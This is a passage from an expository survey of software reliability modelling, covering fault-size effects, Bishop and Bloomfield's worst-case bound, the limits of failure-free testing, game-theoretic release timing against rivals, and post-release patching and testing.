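Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If the times are in seconds, the record matches that of the program with 136 faults. The exponential Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to that program gives a mean time to failure of about 2,600 seconds at the 130th failure, two and a half times the estimate in the table. A team that relied on that curve would have thought the program much more reliable than it was.

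The models have nevertheless been used in demanding projects. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) combined reliability predictions with stopping rules and a risk analysis for the Space Shuttle's flight software. He argued that predictions can increase trust in such software.

### Faults of very different sizes

Littlewood and Strigini attribute the diminishing returns to the fact that some faults cause failures often and others very rarely. Testers tend to find the first kind earlier, so as testing goes on, faults become harder to find and removing each one improves the program less.

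The best-known evidence is Adams's 1984 study of large IBM software systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in his data each caused a failure only about once in every 5,000 years of running time. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes comes from fixing the few faults that cause frequent failures, which show up early in a product's life. For the rest, it is usually better to wait until a user has a problem, because every fix can introduce a new fault. In some large systems, reliability eventually stopped improving because the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

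A fault that appears once in 5,000 years has a detection rate of about 0.000004 a week, compared with 0.05 in the running example. A year of testing has about a one in 5,000 chance of finding it. Suppose 33 of the example's 100 faults are of this kind and the other 67 have the usual rate. By week 46, testers have found about 60 faults, so about 40 remain, compared with ten in the original example. The failure rate is about 0.33 a week, and the rare faults contribute almost nothing to it. A single customer will probably never notice them. But if 100,000 customers run the program continuously, the rare faults together cause about 13 failures a week.

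The number of residual faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability on its own. Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019), in *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts*, replace it with the total size of the remaining faults. They define the size of a fault as the number of inputs that would eventually pass through it if nobody fixed it, so a fault near the start of a common path through the program is larger than one on a rarely used branch. Testing proceeds in phases and stops when the predicted total size of the faults still to be found drops below a chosen limit. The predictions are Bayesian and account for testers being more likely to find large faults. However, nobody can observe the full size of a fault, because testers fix it long before all those inputs arrive.

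### A bound that needs only the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, avoid the problem of unknown fault sizes by assuming the worst. A fault with failure rate λ is still in the program after t weeks of testing with probability exp(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is

λ·exp(−λt).

This is small if λ is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure, and also if λ is large, because testers have almost certainly removed it. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt)·exp(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. The most damaging fault after t weeks is therefore one that appears once every t weeks on average. It contributes 1/(e·t), where e is 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. A program that started with N faults thus has an expected failure rate of at most

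N/(e·t).

The bound contains no detection rate, so a team does not have to fit a curve. The team needs only an estimate of N, which could come from the program's length and the developer's past record.

| Weeks of testing | Failure rate per week, Goel–Okumoto | Upper bound with N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 46 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |

At week 20 the exponential curve and the bound agree, because every fault in the example appears once in 20 weeks on average, which is the worst possible rate at that moment. After that, the curve falls by the same factor every 20 weeks, while the bound only halves each time total testing time doubles. The example needed 91 weeks of testing for a 95% chance of a failure-free first week, but a team that relied on the bound alone would need about 720 weeks, or nearly 14 years.

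Like the growth models, the bound still assumes stable use, independent faults and immediate, perfect repair. Bishop and Bloomfield show what happens when these conditions fail. If the team needs d failures to diagnose a fault, the bound is d times as high. If a repair introduces a new fault, time for that fault is counted from the repair, which makes little difference in the long run. If users switch to a previously unused part of the program, the failure rate can jump above the bound and stay there until they have used that part for some time.

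They compared the bound with records from several projects. In the PODS experiment, three programs written for the same purpose contained 31 distinct faults. Most of the times between failures were longer than the bound requires, and the only one far shorter came from a faulty repair. For two of Musa's datasets they did not know the true number of faults, so they assumed one and a half times the number found. The failure rate sometimes exceeded the bound in the short run but roughly followed it in the long run. For one of these datasets, apparently the same record of 136 faults, the assumption gave about 200. The eventual count was 188, so this was a much better estimate than the 142 from the fitted curve.

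The bound was far too pessimistic for Tropico-R, a telephone switch whose mean time to failure was at times more than ten times the minimum set by the bound. Differences in the faults' failure rates should produce such a gap, because only a few faults can be at the worst rate at any one time. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound overstates the overall failure rate by a factor of about four if the faults' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude.

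Measuring the failure rate at the start narrows the gap. With that measurement and a flexible family of distributions for the fault rates, Bishop and Bloomfield predicted, to within a factor of three, the switch's improvement from about one failure a day to about one a year. They later obtained a tighter bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, they also derived a worst-case probability that the program survives a given time without failing.

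### What failure-free testing can show

Some systems have to be so reliable that testers should never see a failure. Critical systems in civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years could still have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

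Suppose a program has run for t0 hours of realistic testing without a failure. If its failure rate is λ, the probability of this result was exp(−λ·t0). An observer who gave every value of λ the same weight beforehand should now believe that λ follows the density t0·exp(−λ·t0). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, exp(−λt), over this density gives

t0/(t0 + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. For a 99% chance of getting through the next t hours, it must already have run without failure for 99 times as long. Another common starting assumption gives low failure rates more weight, in proportion to 1/√λ, where λ is the failure rate. It raises the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours from 50% to 71%, but makes little difference when the target is a million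 times longer than the test.

Classical statistics gives much the same result. If a program's failure rate is one per billion hours or higher, its chance of running for t hours without failure is at most exp(−t/10⁹). This drops to 5% when t is −ln(0.05) × 10⁹, or about three billion hours. A failure-free test of that length is therefore needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours. The test would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the program, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

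Teams can reach modest targets this way. A reactor shutdown system that may fail at most once in 1,000 demands must handle 4,603 demands in a row without failing to give 99% confidence that it meets this target. If it fails once and the team fixes the fault, the count should start again, because the fix may have made things worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do.

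Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether a growth model could shorten the test by extrapolating from the failures a team did see. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as six faults were removed. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each removal cut the chance of failure to about a quarter of its previous value. At that rate, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 removals, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

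Even that extrapolation is optimistic, because the last three steps in the data cut the failure probability by an average of only about a third, far less than the fitted line implies. Speeding up the tests helps, but not enough. For a system that receives one input a minute and can be tested 1,000 times faster than in real use, Butler and Finelli still estimate 19 to 66 years of testing.

### Other kinds of evidence

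Littlewood and Strigini accept evidence other than testing, such as a developer's good record or a proof that the program meets its specification, but find that it adds less than people hope. If a development method has produced ten successes in ten projects, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that the next project will succeed is 11/12. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is a weak basis for a claim about one failure in a billion hours. A proof can contain errors, and it covers a formal description of the system, which may leave out something about the real world.

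Redundancy is another possible solution, but it relies on different versions of a program failing independently. If two versions did so, and each failed on one demand in 10,000, both would fail on the same demand once in 100 million. But experiments have found that separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli add that nobody could verify independence at the level required, because the joint failures that matter are too rare to observe in a test of practical length.

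Designers can also require less of software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. *Design for Validation* similarly argues that a system's reliability should not depend directly on any quantity that engineers cannot determine accurately.

Standards bodies have mostly relied on good practice instead. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical category of software but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and criticised two groups of readers: engineers who reject probabilities for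 design faults, and people who argue that aircraft software should be certified without trying to prove a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because such proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. They also deny having set a universal limit, since what a team can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the team can do. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubts were then whether the simulation was realistic and whether testers would recognise a wrong output.

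If they were rewriting the 1993 paper, they say, they would put more emphasis on confidence, including confidence that a program has no faults at all. This matters because a belief in perfection changes the arithmetic of failure-free testing. Suppose an assessor gives a probability of p0 that the program will never fail, and has no opinion about its failure rate if it is imperfect. *Conservative Bayesian inference* fills the gap with whatever failure rate makes the prediction worst. If the program has run cleanly for t0 hours and its failure rate when imperfect is λ, the chance of another t0 clean hours is

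[p0 + (1 − p0)·exp(−2λ·t0)]/[p0 + (1 − p0)·exp(−λ·t0)].

With p0 = 0.5, the minimum of this probability over all λ is 83%, compared with 50% under the flat prior. With p0 = 0.1, the minimum is 48%. It decreases over a longer period but never falls below p0, however long the program stays in use, whereas the chance of never failing is zero under the flat prior.

An assessor who can state an average failure rate but not a whole distribution can use a simpler safeguard and treat that average as the true rate. This never overstates the chance of survival, because that chance is always higher when the rate is uncertain than when it is known to equal the average. Under the flat prior, the average rate after t0 hours without failure is 1/t0, so this method puts the chance of surviving another t0 hours at exp(−1), or 37%, instead of the 50% from the full distribution.

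An assessor still has to justify p0 but has little data to do so with. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even after two decades of better proof tools, nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

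## Releasing against a rival, 1995 to 2020

In a contested market, the cost of a week's delay depends on what rivals do, because a rival may release first and take customers who never come back. The models described so far do not include this effect. In 1995, operations researchers began to treat the release decision as a game between two developers. In a simpler case, the rival releases at a random time, regardless of what the developer does.

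### A rival who does not react

Let q be the rival's weekly hazard of releasing, and let V be the profit the developer loses if the rival gets there first. The chance that the rival has released by week T is then 1 − exp(−qT), and the developer minimises

C(T) + V·[1 − exp(−qT)],

where C(T) is the expected cost in the Okumoto–Goel model. This formula and the figures that follow from it extend the running example and do not come from a published study.

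Another week of testing now costs c3 plus the expected loss from the rival arriving during that week, qV·exp(−qT). The best date balances this against the saving on field faults:

ab(c2 − c1)·exp(−bT) = c3 + qV·exp(−qT).

A slow rival with q = 0.01 needs 100 weeks on average. If the prize is V = 1,000, the two sides are equal just before week 28, so the best release date moves from week 46 to week 28, and the program ships with 25 faults instead of 10. The expected cost is 731, compared with 799 if the team ignored the rival and waited until week 46.

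A constant delay cost of w = qV = 10 would have moved the release further, to week 24, because it would not fade with time as the threat from a rival does. By week 28 there is a 24% chance that the rival has already released, in which case the prize is lost whether or not the developer waits longer.

With a fast rival the fading matters much more. If q is 0.2, the rival needs only five weeks on average, and the best date responds to the prize in a completely different way:

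| Prize V ($ thousand) | Best release, slow rival (q = 0.01) | Best release, fast rival (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | week 46 | week 46 |
| 500 | week 35 | week 46 |
| 1,000 | week 28 | week 0 |
| 2,000 | week 16 | week 0 |
| 4,500 | week 0 | week 0 |

Against the fast rival, the team does not change its plan until V reaches about 670. It then cuts testing from 46 weeks to none, which raises the number of residual faults from 10 to 100.

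A fast rival will almost certainly have released before testing has achieved much. A team that waits until week 46 has practically no chance of keeping the prize, V, so its total cost is 430 + V. A team that releases at once keeps the prize, but its faults cost 1,100. The two totals are equal when V is 670, which is the net saving from testing. At that value, a compromise date is worse than either. A team that releases in week 8 has an 80% chance of having already lost the prize, two-thirds of the faults are still in the program, and the expected cost is about 1,345.

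A bigger prize brings the release forward gradually if q is below b, the detection rate, because the threat then fades more slowly than the gains from testing. If q is far enough above b, the threat fades first, and cost has two low points at different dates. As the prize grows, the best release date can then jump from the later one to the earlier one. In the example, the jump appears once q exceeds about 0.056 a week, slightly more than b.

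All this assumes that the team cannot see whether the rival has released, or cannot change its plan in response. If it can do both, it may as well continue testing until week 46 once the rival appears, because the prize is lost. Against the slow rival with V = 1,000, the team now plans to release in week 25 instead of week 28, and its expected cost falls from 731 to 715. Against the fast rival with V = 670, it plans to release after about four weeks unless the rival appears first, and the cost falls from 1,100 to 1,027. The planned date also now falls smoothly as the prize grows, without the jump, and reaches zero when V is about 895, so good information about a rival can prevent an all-or-nothing decision.

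### The release game of 1995

A real rival also chooses its release date, and each developer has to consider when the other will release. In a *release game*, two developers each choose a release time, and the payoff depends on both times. Zeephongsekul and Chiera (1995) introduced the first such model in *Optimal software release policy based on a two-person game of timing*.

The products do the same job and have the same life of L weeks. A developer that releases at week t sells its product with probability A(t). This probability is zero at week 0, rises to a single peak and falls back to zero at week L. Ruggeri and Soyer explain that the product is too unreliable to sell early on and obsolete late in its life.

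Let p be the price of the product and C(t) the Okumoto–Goel cost, counting only the faults that appear before week L. If a developer releases at x and the rival releases later, the developer's expected profit is

pA(x) − C(x).

If the rival released earlier, at y, the developer can make the sale only if the rival failed to, so its expected profit is

p[1 − A(y)]A(x) − C(x).

A developer with no rival would maximise the first expression. The best release date lies between the week in which cost is lowest and the week in which success is most likely. For example, suppose the program in the running example has a life of 100 weeks, A(t) is a parabola with a peak of 0.8 in week 50, and the product sells for $2 million. Cost is lowest in week 46, and the best release date is just after week 49, with an expected profit of 1,176.

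With a rival, no fixed release date is safe. If costs are ignored and the rival is certain to release at the peak, the developer earns 0.80p by releasing just before the rival, but only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16p by releasing just after. The developer therefore releases slightly earlier, the rival has the same reason to release earlier still, and so on. This undercutting stops paying when the probability of success at release has fallen to about 0.44. If the rival releases when that probability is 0.40, the developer does better to wait for the peak and earn 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48p. But a rival who knew that the developer was waiting would wait too, and the undercutting would start again.

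Zeephongsekul and Chiera therefore looked for a Nash equilibrium in *mixed strategies*. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A developer using a mixed strategy draws its release date at random from a chosen probability distribution. The distribution can also describe the rival's uncertainty about when the developer will release, so a manager need not actually pick the date at random.

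### Deriving the equilibrium

Take two identical developers. Let s be the earliest date on which either might release, f(y) the density of the rival's release date, and g(s) = pA(s) − C(s) the profit from releasing first at s. A developer that releases at x expects

pA(x)·[1 − ∫A(y)f(y)dy] − C(x),

where the integral runs from s to x and gives the chance that the rival has already released and made the sale.

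A developer will only randomise between dates that earn it the same amount. At x = s the integral is zero and the profit is g(s), so the profit must be g(s) at every other date in use. Rearranging gives

1 − ∫A(y)f(y)dy = [C(x) + g(s)]/[pA(x)].

Differentiating both sides with respect to x and solving for f gives the equilibrium density:

f(x) = {[C(x) + g(s)]·A′(x) − C′(x)·A(x)}/[pA(x)³].

The remaining unknown is s, which has to make the density add up to 1.

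Without costs the calculation is short. The density becomes A(s)A′(x)/A(x)³, and its integral from s to the peak depends only on success at those two dates. Writing z for A(s) and using a peak of 0.8, the condition is

½·(1/z − z/0.64) = 1,

which gives z = 0.38. The earliest release therefore comes when success is only 0.38, and each developer's expected profit is 0.38p, compared with 0.80p for a developer without a rival.

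On the parabola, the chance of success reaches 38% in week 14, when the program still contains 50 faults. Waiting another week would raise that chance by about 6% of its current value. The rival has a 16% chance per week of releasing, and 38% of its releases succeed, so waiting also carries a 6% chance of losing the sale. The two effects cancel, so the developer is willing to release then or later. Half of all releases come by week 19.

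Racing accounts for only part of the lost profit. If both developers waited for the peak and drew lots for who went first, each would expect (0.80 + 0.16)/2 = 0.48p. Sharing one customer with a competitor therefore lowers expected profit from 0.80p to 0.48p, and racing lowers it further to 0.38p.

Racing also hurts the customer, who would buy from one of the developers with probability 96% if both waited, but does so with probability only 77% when they race. A single patient developer would make the sale with probability 80%. If the highest probability of success a product can reach is below 75%, however, two racing developers are more likely to make a sale between them than one developer alone.

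Racing reduces profits more when there are costs. With the running example's costs and a price of $2 million, the earliest release is in about week 17, with 44 faults left, and half of all releases come before week 22. The expected profit is about 275, compared with 1,176 without a rival and 536 if both developers waited and drew lots. The earliest release is later than it would be without costs because a developer has its own reason to find faults before users do.

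### Can a developer see the rival's release?

The mathematics of release games comes from models of duels and shooting contests, in which each contestant has one bullet and shoots more accurately the longer he waits. *On a Three-Person Marksmanship Contest* (Kurisu, 1980) calls such a contest *noisy* if each player knows when the others have fired, and *silent* if nobody does. Likewise, a developer can see whether its rival has released only in a noisy release game, where it can then choose a new date.

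In *The Software Release Games Revised* (1999), Ito, Dohi and colleagues pointed out that the game Zeephongsekul and Chiera had described as noisy is silent. In the payoff formulas, a developer keeps to its original release date even after its rival has released. The equilibrium above therefore applies to developers who keep their plans secret until it is too late for their rival to respond. This is an odd assumption for a large commercial product, whose launch is public.

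Ito and colleagues solved two noisy versions, in which a developer can see when its rival releases. If the rival releases and fails to make the sale, the developer in one version waits for the date that maximises its own expected profit, and in the other for the date with the highest chance of success, regardless of cost. Dohi, Teraoka and Osaki published the noisy and silent strategies in a journal article, *Software Release Games* (2000).

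Without costs, the two noisy versions are the same. A developer that releases first when success is z earns zp, and one that lets its rival go first and then waits for the peak earns 0.8(1 − z)p. These are equal when z is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. Both developers prefer to wait before that point and to go first after it. One releases at that point, in week 17 on the parabola, and the other waits until week 50. Each expects 0.44p, provided that the other is ready to release a moment later if the first hesitates.

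| Situation, without costs | First release | Residual faults then | Expected profit each | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | week 50 | 8 | 0.80p | 80% |
| Two developers who wait and draw lots | week 50 | 8 | 0.48p | 96% |
| Two developers, releases visible | week 17 | 43 | 0.44p | 89% |
| Two developers, releases hidden | week 14 or later | 50 or fewer | 0.38p | 77% |

Visibility helps because the second developer, knowing the race is over, no longer hurries. It uses the remaining weeks to improve its product, so the customer has a good chance of getting something that works even if the first product fails. The comparison is less reliable when costs are included. In the noisy version that maximises profit, Ito and colleagues multiply the second developer's whole profit, including costs, by the chance that the first one failed. A developer whose rival succeeds therefore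 pays nothing, even for testing it has already done, which overstates the benefit of going second.

Zeephongsekul studied a leader–follower version in 1996, in a paper that Ito and colleagues cite as *Stackelberg strategy solution for optimal software release policies*. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice and the follower responds to it. In the costless example, if the leader commits to a date with success above 0.44, the follower releases just before it. The leader does best by committing to the date when success is exactly 0.44, and the follower then waits for the peak. Each again earns 0.44p, so a credible announcement leaves both better off than in the silent game. A leader that promised to wait until week 50 would earn only 0.16p, because the follower would release just before then.

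A market can also close before either developer releases, for example if a third company's product takes it. Saito and Dohi (2015), in *Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination*, brought contests that end at a random moment into one framework of five games. They derived Nash strategies for some of the games and Stackelberg strategies for others.

### Errors in the published solutions

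The density derived above is correct between two dates, but those dates have proved difficult to find. In the 1995 method, the analyst guesses the earliest date, works out the last date at which the density is positive, checks whether the probabilities add up to 1 and, if they don't, guesses again. Ito and colleagues object that this search may not lead to a unique answer, and that for some inputs it leads to none. Dohi and colleagues call the difficulty with the 1995 solution a "fatal problem".

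The 1995 formulas also give each developer its own earliest date. If the developers differ, these dates can differ too, and the developer with the earlier date would do better to wait until just before the other's. Ito and colleagues therefore use a single earliest date for both and fix the last date at the peak of success, or at the earlier peak if there are two, so the earliest date is the only unknown. If one developer's probabilities then add up to less than 1, it releases on the last date with the remaining probability.

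This is much easier to compute, but for two identical developers it works only if cost is lowest exactly when success peaks, or if there are no costs. The rival is certain to have released by the peak date, so a developer that waits a little longer runs no extra risk, and success is flat at its peak. If costs are still falling then, the developer gains by continuing to test, and the proposed strategies are not an equilibrium. If costs are already rising, the formula gives a negative probability density just before the peak, which is impossible.

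In the running example, cost is lowest in week 46, the density turns negative in week 49, and success peaks in week 50. Stopping at week 49 instead, as the 1995 method requires, gives a valid equilibrium. A developer gains nothing by releasing before week 17, when the profit from going first is still rising, or after week 49, when further delay reduces profit even though the rival has already released. The correction is tiny here but could be large for a product whose market peaks well before or after its cheapest release date.

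One of Ito and colleagues' noisy solutions has a different flaw. Under certain conditions, both developers release with positive probability on the same final date. The payoff formulas treat a tie as if each developer had come second, so either one could do better by releasing a moment earlier. The pair of strategies is therefore not stable.

In *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games*, Saito and Dohi (2020) report faults in the original 1995 paper and in the 2000 paper, which Dohi co-wrote. They show that equilibria exist in the silent and noisy games under some conditions on the parameters. It is therefore unsafe to apply either earlier paper's formulas to a new product without checking that no other release date would give a higher payoff.

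These corrections do not change the payoffs or the indifference argument that produces the density. Wherever a mixed equilibrium of this kind exists in the silent game, a developer's expected payoff is only what it would earn by releasing first on the earliest date in use. For identical developers, that is less than a single developer would earn. The costless example is also unchanged, because its last date is the peak under either method. Only the general formulas for the last date and for the probability of releasing on it need care.

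### Where the success curve comes from

Faults affect the release game only through the cost C(t). The model assumes the success curve A(t) and doesn't connect it to the number of faults that customers would encounter. If testers became twice as good at finding faults, developers would save money on repairs, but their products would be no more likely to sell on any given date.

One can instead build the curve from the reliability model. Suppose that a customer buys only if the product survives a one-week trial without failing, and that interest declines linearly to zero over 100 weeks. The probability of success is then the probability of a failure-free week multiplied by the share of the product's life that remains. In the running example this curve also peaks in week 50, but only at 0.34. In the costless silent game, the earliest release now comes in week 31 instead of week 14, with 22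 faults instead of 50. The rival reduces expected profit from 0.34p to 0.24p, a much smaller proportional loss than with the parabola.

The race is milder because a rival whose product often fails its trial is less of a threat, and because releasing early is less attractive when a program full of faults would almost never pass. The first weeks of testing raise the chance of a sale only slightly on this curve, whereas on the parabola they raise it faster than any later weeks do. The amount of testing that competition removes therefore depends heavily on how well customers can detect an unreliable product.

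Ruggeri and Soyer raise two further objections. The payoffs suit a market with one customer who buys once, because one developer's sale rules out the other's. With many customers, both could sell, and the later developer might cut its price to make up for arriving second. Ruggeri and Soyer suggest making each developer's price depend on the other's chance of success.

Ruggeri and Soyer also object that both developers must know both success curves. Ito and colleagues justify this assumption by past experience, but a developer often has only a rough idea of how good the rival's product is. Ruggeri and Soyer recommend *adversarial risk analysis*, in which the analyst advises one developer and describes the rival's unknown curve with a probability distribution. The developer can then forecast the rival's release date and choose its best response. If the forecast is a constant hazard, the simple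 calculation with q and V applies again, but q must now be derived from assumptions about what the rival wants.

### Two firms and word of mouth

In a market with many customers, release timing also matters because early buyers tell later ones what they think. In *Optimal Release Strategy for the Competing Software Vendors Based on Word-of-Mouth Effect*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) model two firms over two periods. Each firm can sell a limited version in the first period and replace it with a full version in the second, or it can sell only the full version. It chooses based on the word of mouth it expects its product to generate, which can help or harm later sales.

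In most cases the firm that expects better word of mouth releases early and its rival delays. Firms facing competition are more likely to release early than a monopolist, especially when competition is strong. This agrees with the release game, but the mechanism is different. Here the firms compete for a whole market over two periods, and the first to release does not shut the other out.

Rivalry can lead a firm to release a product that it expects buyers to criticise. If a firm expects very poor word of mouth and its competitor expects very good word of mouth, both release early. A monopolist that expected such a poor reception would always delay. When both firms expect mildly negative word of mouth, the usual order can also reverse, and the firm with the worse prospects may release early while the other waits.

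Wang and colleagues also find cases in which both firms delay, even though both would earn more if both released early. This happens when the two expect nearly the same word of mouth. It is a prisoner's dilemma, because neither firm has a reason to release early on its own, and by following their own interests both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the 1995 game, both developers lose by releasing too soon, so an agreement to wait would help them. The two firms here already wait, so they would benefit from an agreement to release early instead.

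Market growth affects which problem is more likely. In a fast-growing market both firms are more inclined to delay, plausibly because most buyers have yet to arrive and will see the full version. In a shrinking market they are more inclined to release early. Wang and colleagues find that what is best for the firms is sometimes, but not always, best for society.

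## Patches and testing after release, 2006 to 2024

In most of the models described so far, testing ends on the day the product ships. A developer that can send out patches, which are updates that repair copies already in use, can keep testing after that day. It then chooses two dates, one for release and one for the end of testing. Between those dates, both testers and users find faults in the program.

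### Cheap repairs

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that can release a buggy product early and pay to repair it later. Patching is a fixed cost, because applying a finished patch to another copy costs almost nothing. A fix that costs $50,000 to write and saves each user $1 is worth making for 100,000 users but not for 10,000. The larger the market, the more a vendor gains by releasing early, with more bugs, and patching afterwards. Market size has no such effect on the quality of physical goods, because every repair costs money.

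They also find that a software monopolist releases later than is best for society, and with fewer bugs. This is probably because a monopolist's high price keeps some customers away, leaving fewer to share the cost of patches. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second firm. The firm whose product is worth more to customers then always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better patches.

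Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, compare vendors whose customers run the software themselves with vendors that run it for customers over the internet. The second kind bear more of the cost of defects. In the Okumoto–Goel rule a higher c2 always delays release, but Choudhary and Zhang find that these vendors release earlier, with more defects, and patch a smaller share of them. They also earn more, perhaps because customers will pay more for a product with defects when the vendor bears much of the cost.

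### Two dates

Jiang and Sarkar put the two dates into a reliability-growth model in 2003 and showed with a numerical example that total cost could fall a good deal. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, solved a more general version with calculus. Their solution carries over to the running example with a few additions:

- Testers keep working after release until week S, at the same detection rate b and the same weekly cost c3.
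- Users find each remaining fault at a rate u of 0.02 a week, two-fifths of the testers' rate, as in Roy and Bagchi's example.
- A fault that testers find after release still costs only c1. The developer repairs every fault at once in all copies, and sending out the patch costs nothing extra.
- Users eventually find every fault that remains when testing ends.
- The delay cost is the quadratic one used earlier, 0.4T², so one more week of delay at week T costs about w(T) = 0.8T.

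Let n_T be the expected number of faults at release and n_S the number when testing ends. Before release faults disappear at the rate b, and afterwards at the rate b + u, so

n_T = a·exp(−bT) and n_S = n_T·exp(−(b + u)(S − T)).

Of the faults that come to light between the two dates, users find the share u/(b + u). The number that users find in all is therefore

F = n_S + [u/(b + u)]·(n_T − n_S),

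and the total cost is c1·a + (c2 − c1)·F + c3·S + 0.4T².

Delay costs nothing more once the product is on the market, so the best S follows the Okumoto–Goel rule with w = 0, and testing ends when

n_S = c3/[b(c2 − c1)].

This is ten faults in the example. Setting the slope of the cost with respect to T to zero gives the number of faults at release:

n_T = n_S + (1 + b/u)·w(T)/[b(c2 − c1)].

Having separate dates for release and the end of testing multiplies the delay cost term by 1 + b/u, which is 3.5 here. The developer therefore accepts more faults at release than it would with a single date whenever delay has a cost, and testing always continues past release.

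| | One date | Two dates |
|---|---|---|
| Release (week) | 18.5 | 9.4 |
| End of testing (week) | 18.5 | 35.6 |
| Faults at release | 40 | 63 |
| Faults that users find | 40 | 25 |
| Total cost ($ thousand) | 726 | 563 |

Roy and Bagchi's example, which uses Jiang and Sarkar's data, starts with 1,000 faults. Setting a separate date for the end of testing cuts the cost from 6,465 to 4,573. Release comes 11.7 time units after the end of development instead of 18.6, and testing continues until 29.7. Their figures imply that the faults remaining at release double from 155 to 311, while the faults that users find fall from 155 to 107.

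### More faults at release, fewer failures in the field

Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012) studied large custom-built systems in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*. They proved, as a general result, that continuing to test after release lowers the expected total cost and makes the best release date earlier. The program then has more undetected faults at release, but users should experience fewer failures.

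The last two results are compatible because a fault present at release harms users only if they meet it before a tester does. If testing stops at release, users meet all 40 remaining faults. If testing continues after release, 63 faults remain at release, but testers find about 38 of them. Users meet the other 25 or so, about 15 before testing ends and ten afterwards.

Jiang and colleagues also find that reliability improves throughout the program's life. In the example, the program released early has fewer faults left at any given calendar date. In week 18.5 it has 33, compared with 40 if it is released later. But its first customers can expect 1.2 failures in the first week after release, compared with 0.8 under the later release.

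Fewer field failures also depend on how the delay cost behaves. Substituting the two conditions into the formula for F gives

F = [c3 + w(T)]/[b(c2 − c1)],

which is also the formula for a single date. Users therefore meet fewer faults under the two-date policy only because it releases earlier, when a week of delay costs less. Jiang and colleagues use a quadratic delay cost, according to Saxena and colleagues, and so get a strict improvement. If every week of delay costs the same, the two policies tie, unless the delay cost is so high that the two-date policy releases at once. With a constant w of 5, for example, the second date moves release from week 32 to week 16 and cuts the cost from 622 to 567, but users find 20 faults either way. The developer gains and its customers get the product sooner, with no reduction in the number of failures.

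Developers rarely know what a delay will cost them. Jiang and colleagues allow for an uncertain market and find that all of their earlier results still hold. Total cost is a linear function of the unknown market loss, so only the average loss matters to a developer that has to fix its dates in advance. If the coefficient in the example is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, instead of being known to be 0.4, the best release is still week 9.4. A developer that learns the true value in time can do better by releasing in week 14 if it is low and week 7 if it is high.

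They also consider a test team that will shrink after release, and find that the developer should then release earlier, even though fewer testers will be left to fix faults. If the team shrinks on a fixed date, any fault still present then becomes more expensive, and an earlier release gets users to help remove faults before that date. The result would not hold if the release itself caused the cut. In the running example, halving the team and its cost on the day of release delays the best release date from week 9.4 to week 12.3.

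### Reports from users

The two-date model assumes a constant user detection rate, though a new product has few users. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, let the rate grow with the number of users and the share of them who agree to send error reports. By 2010, the developers of the Firefox browser were receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day.

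In August and Niculescu's model, the firm stops looking for faults at release and relies on users to report them. Its costs are testing, processing reports, fixing faults and lost goodwill, which rises with the number of users and the density of faults. A user's report costs more to process than a tester's because it may be vague or hard to reproduce. Many reports are duplicates, and August and Niculescu cite a study in which recognising one could take more than 20 minutes.

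When more of its users send reports, a firm releases earlier if goodwill costs are high compared with the cost of processing a report, because users then help to remove the faults that are damaging its reputation. The firm releases later if goodwill costs are low, reports are expensive to process and users together find faults slowly compared with its testers, because it prefers to find more of the faults itself before the reports start to arrive. In one numerical example, doubling the potential market was enough to reverse the second effect, since a larger user base finds faults faster.

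The running example shows a similar effect. If users find faults at a rate of 0.05 a week instead of 0.02, the best release time moves from week 9.4 to week 13.1. A fault costs 11 if a user finds it and 1 if a tester does, and when users find faults faster, testers have less time after release to find them first.

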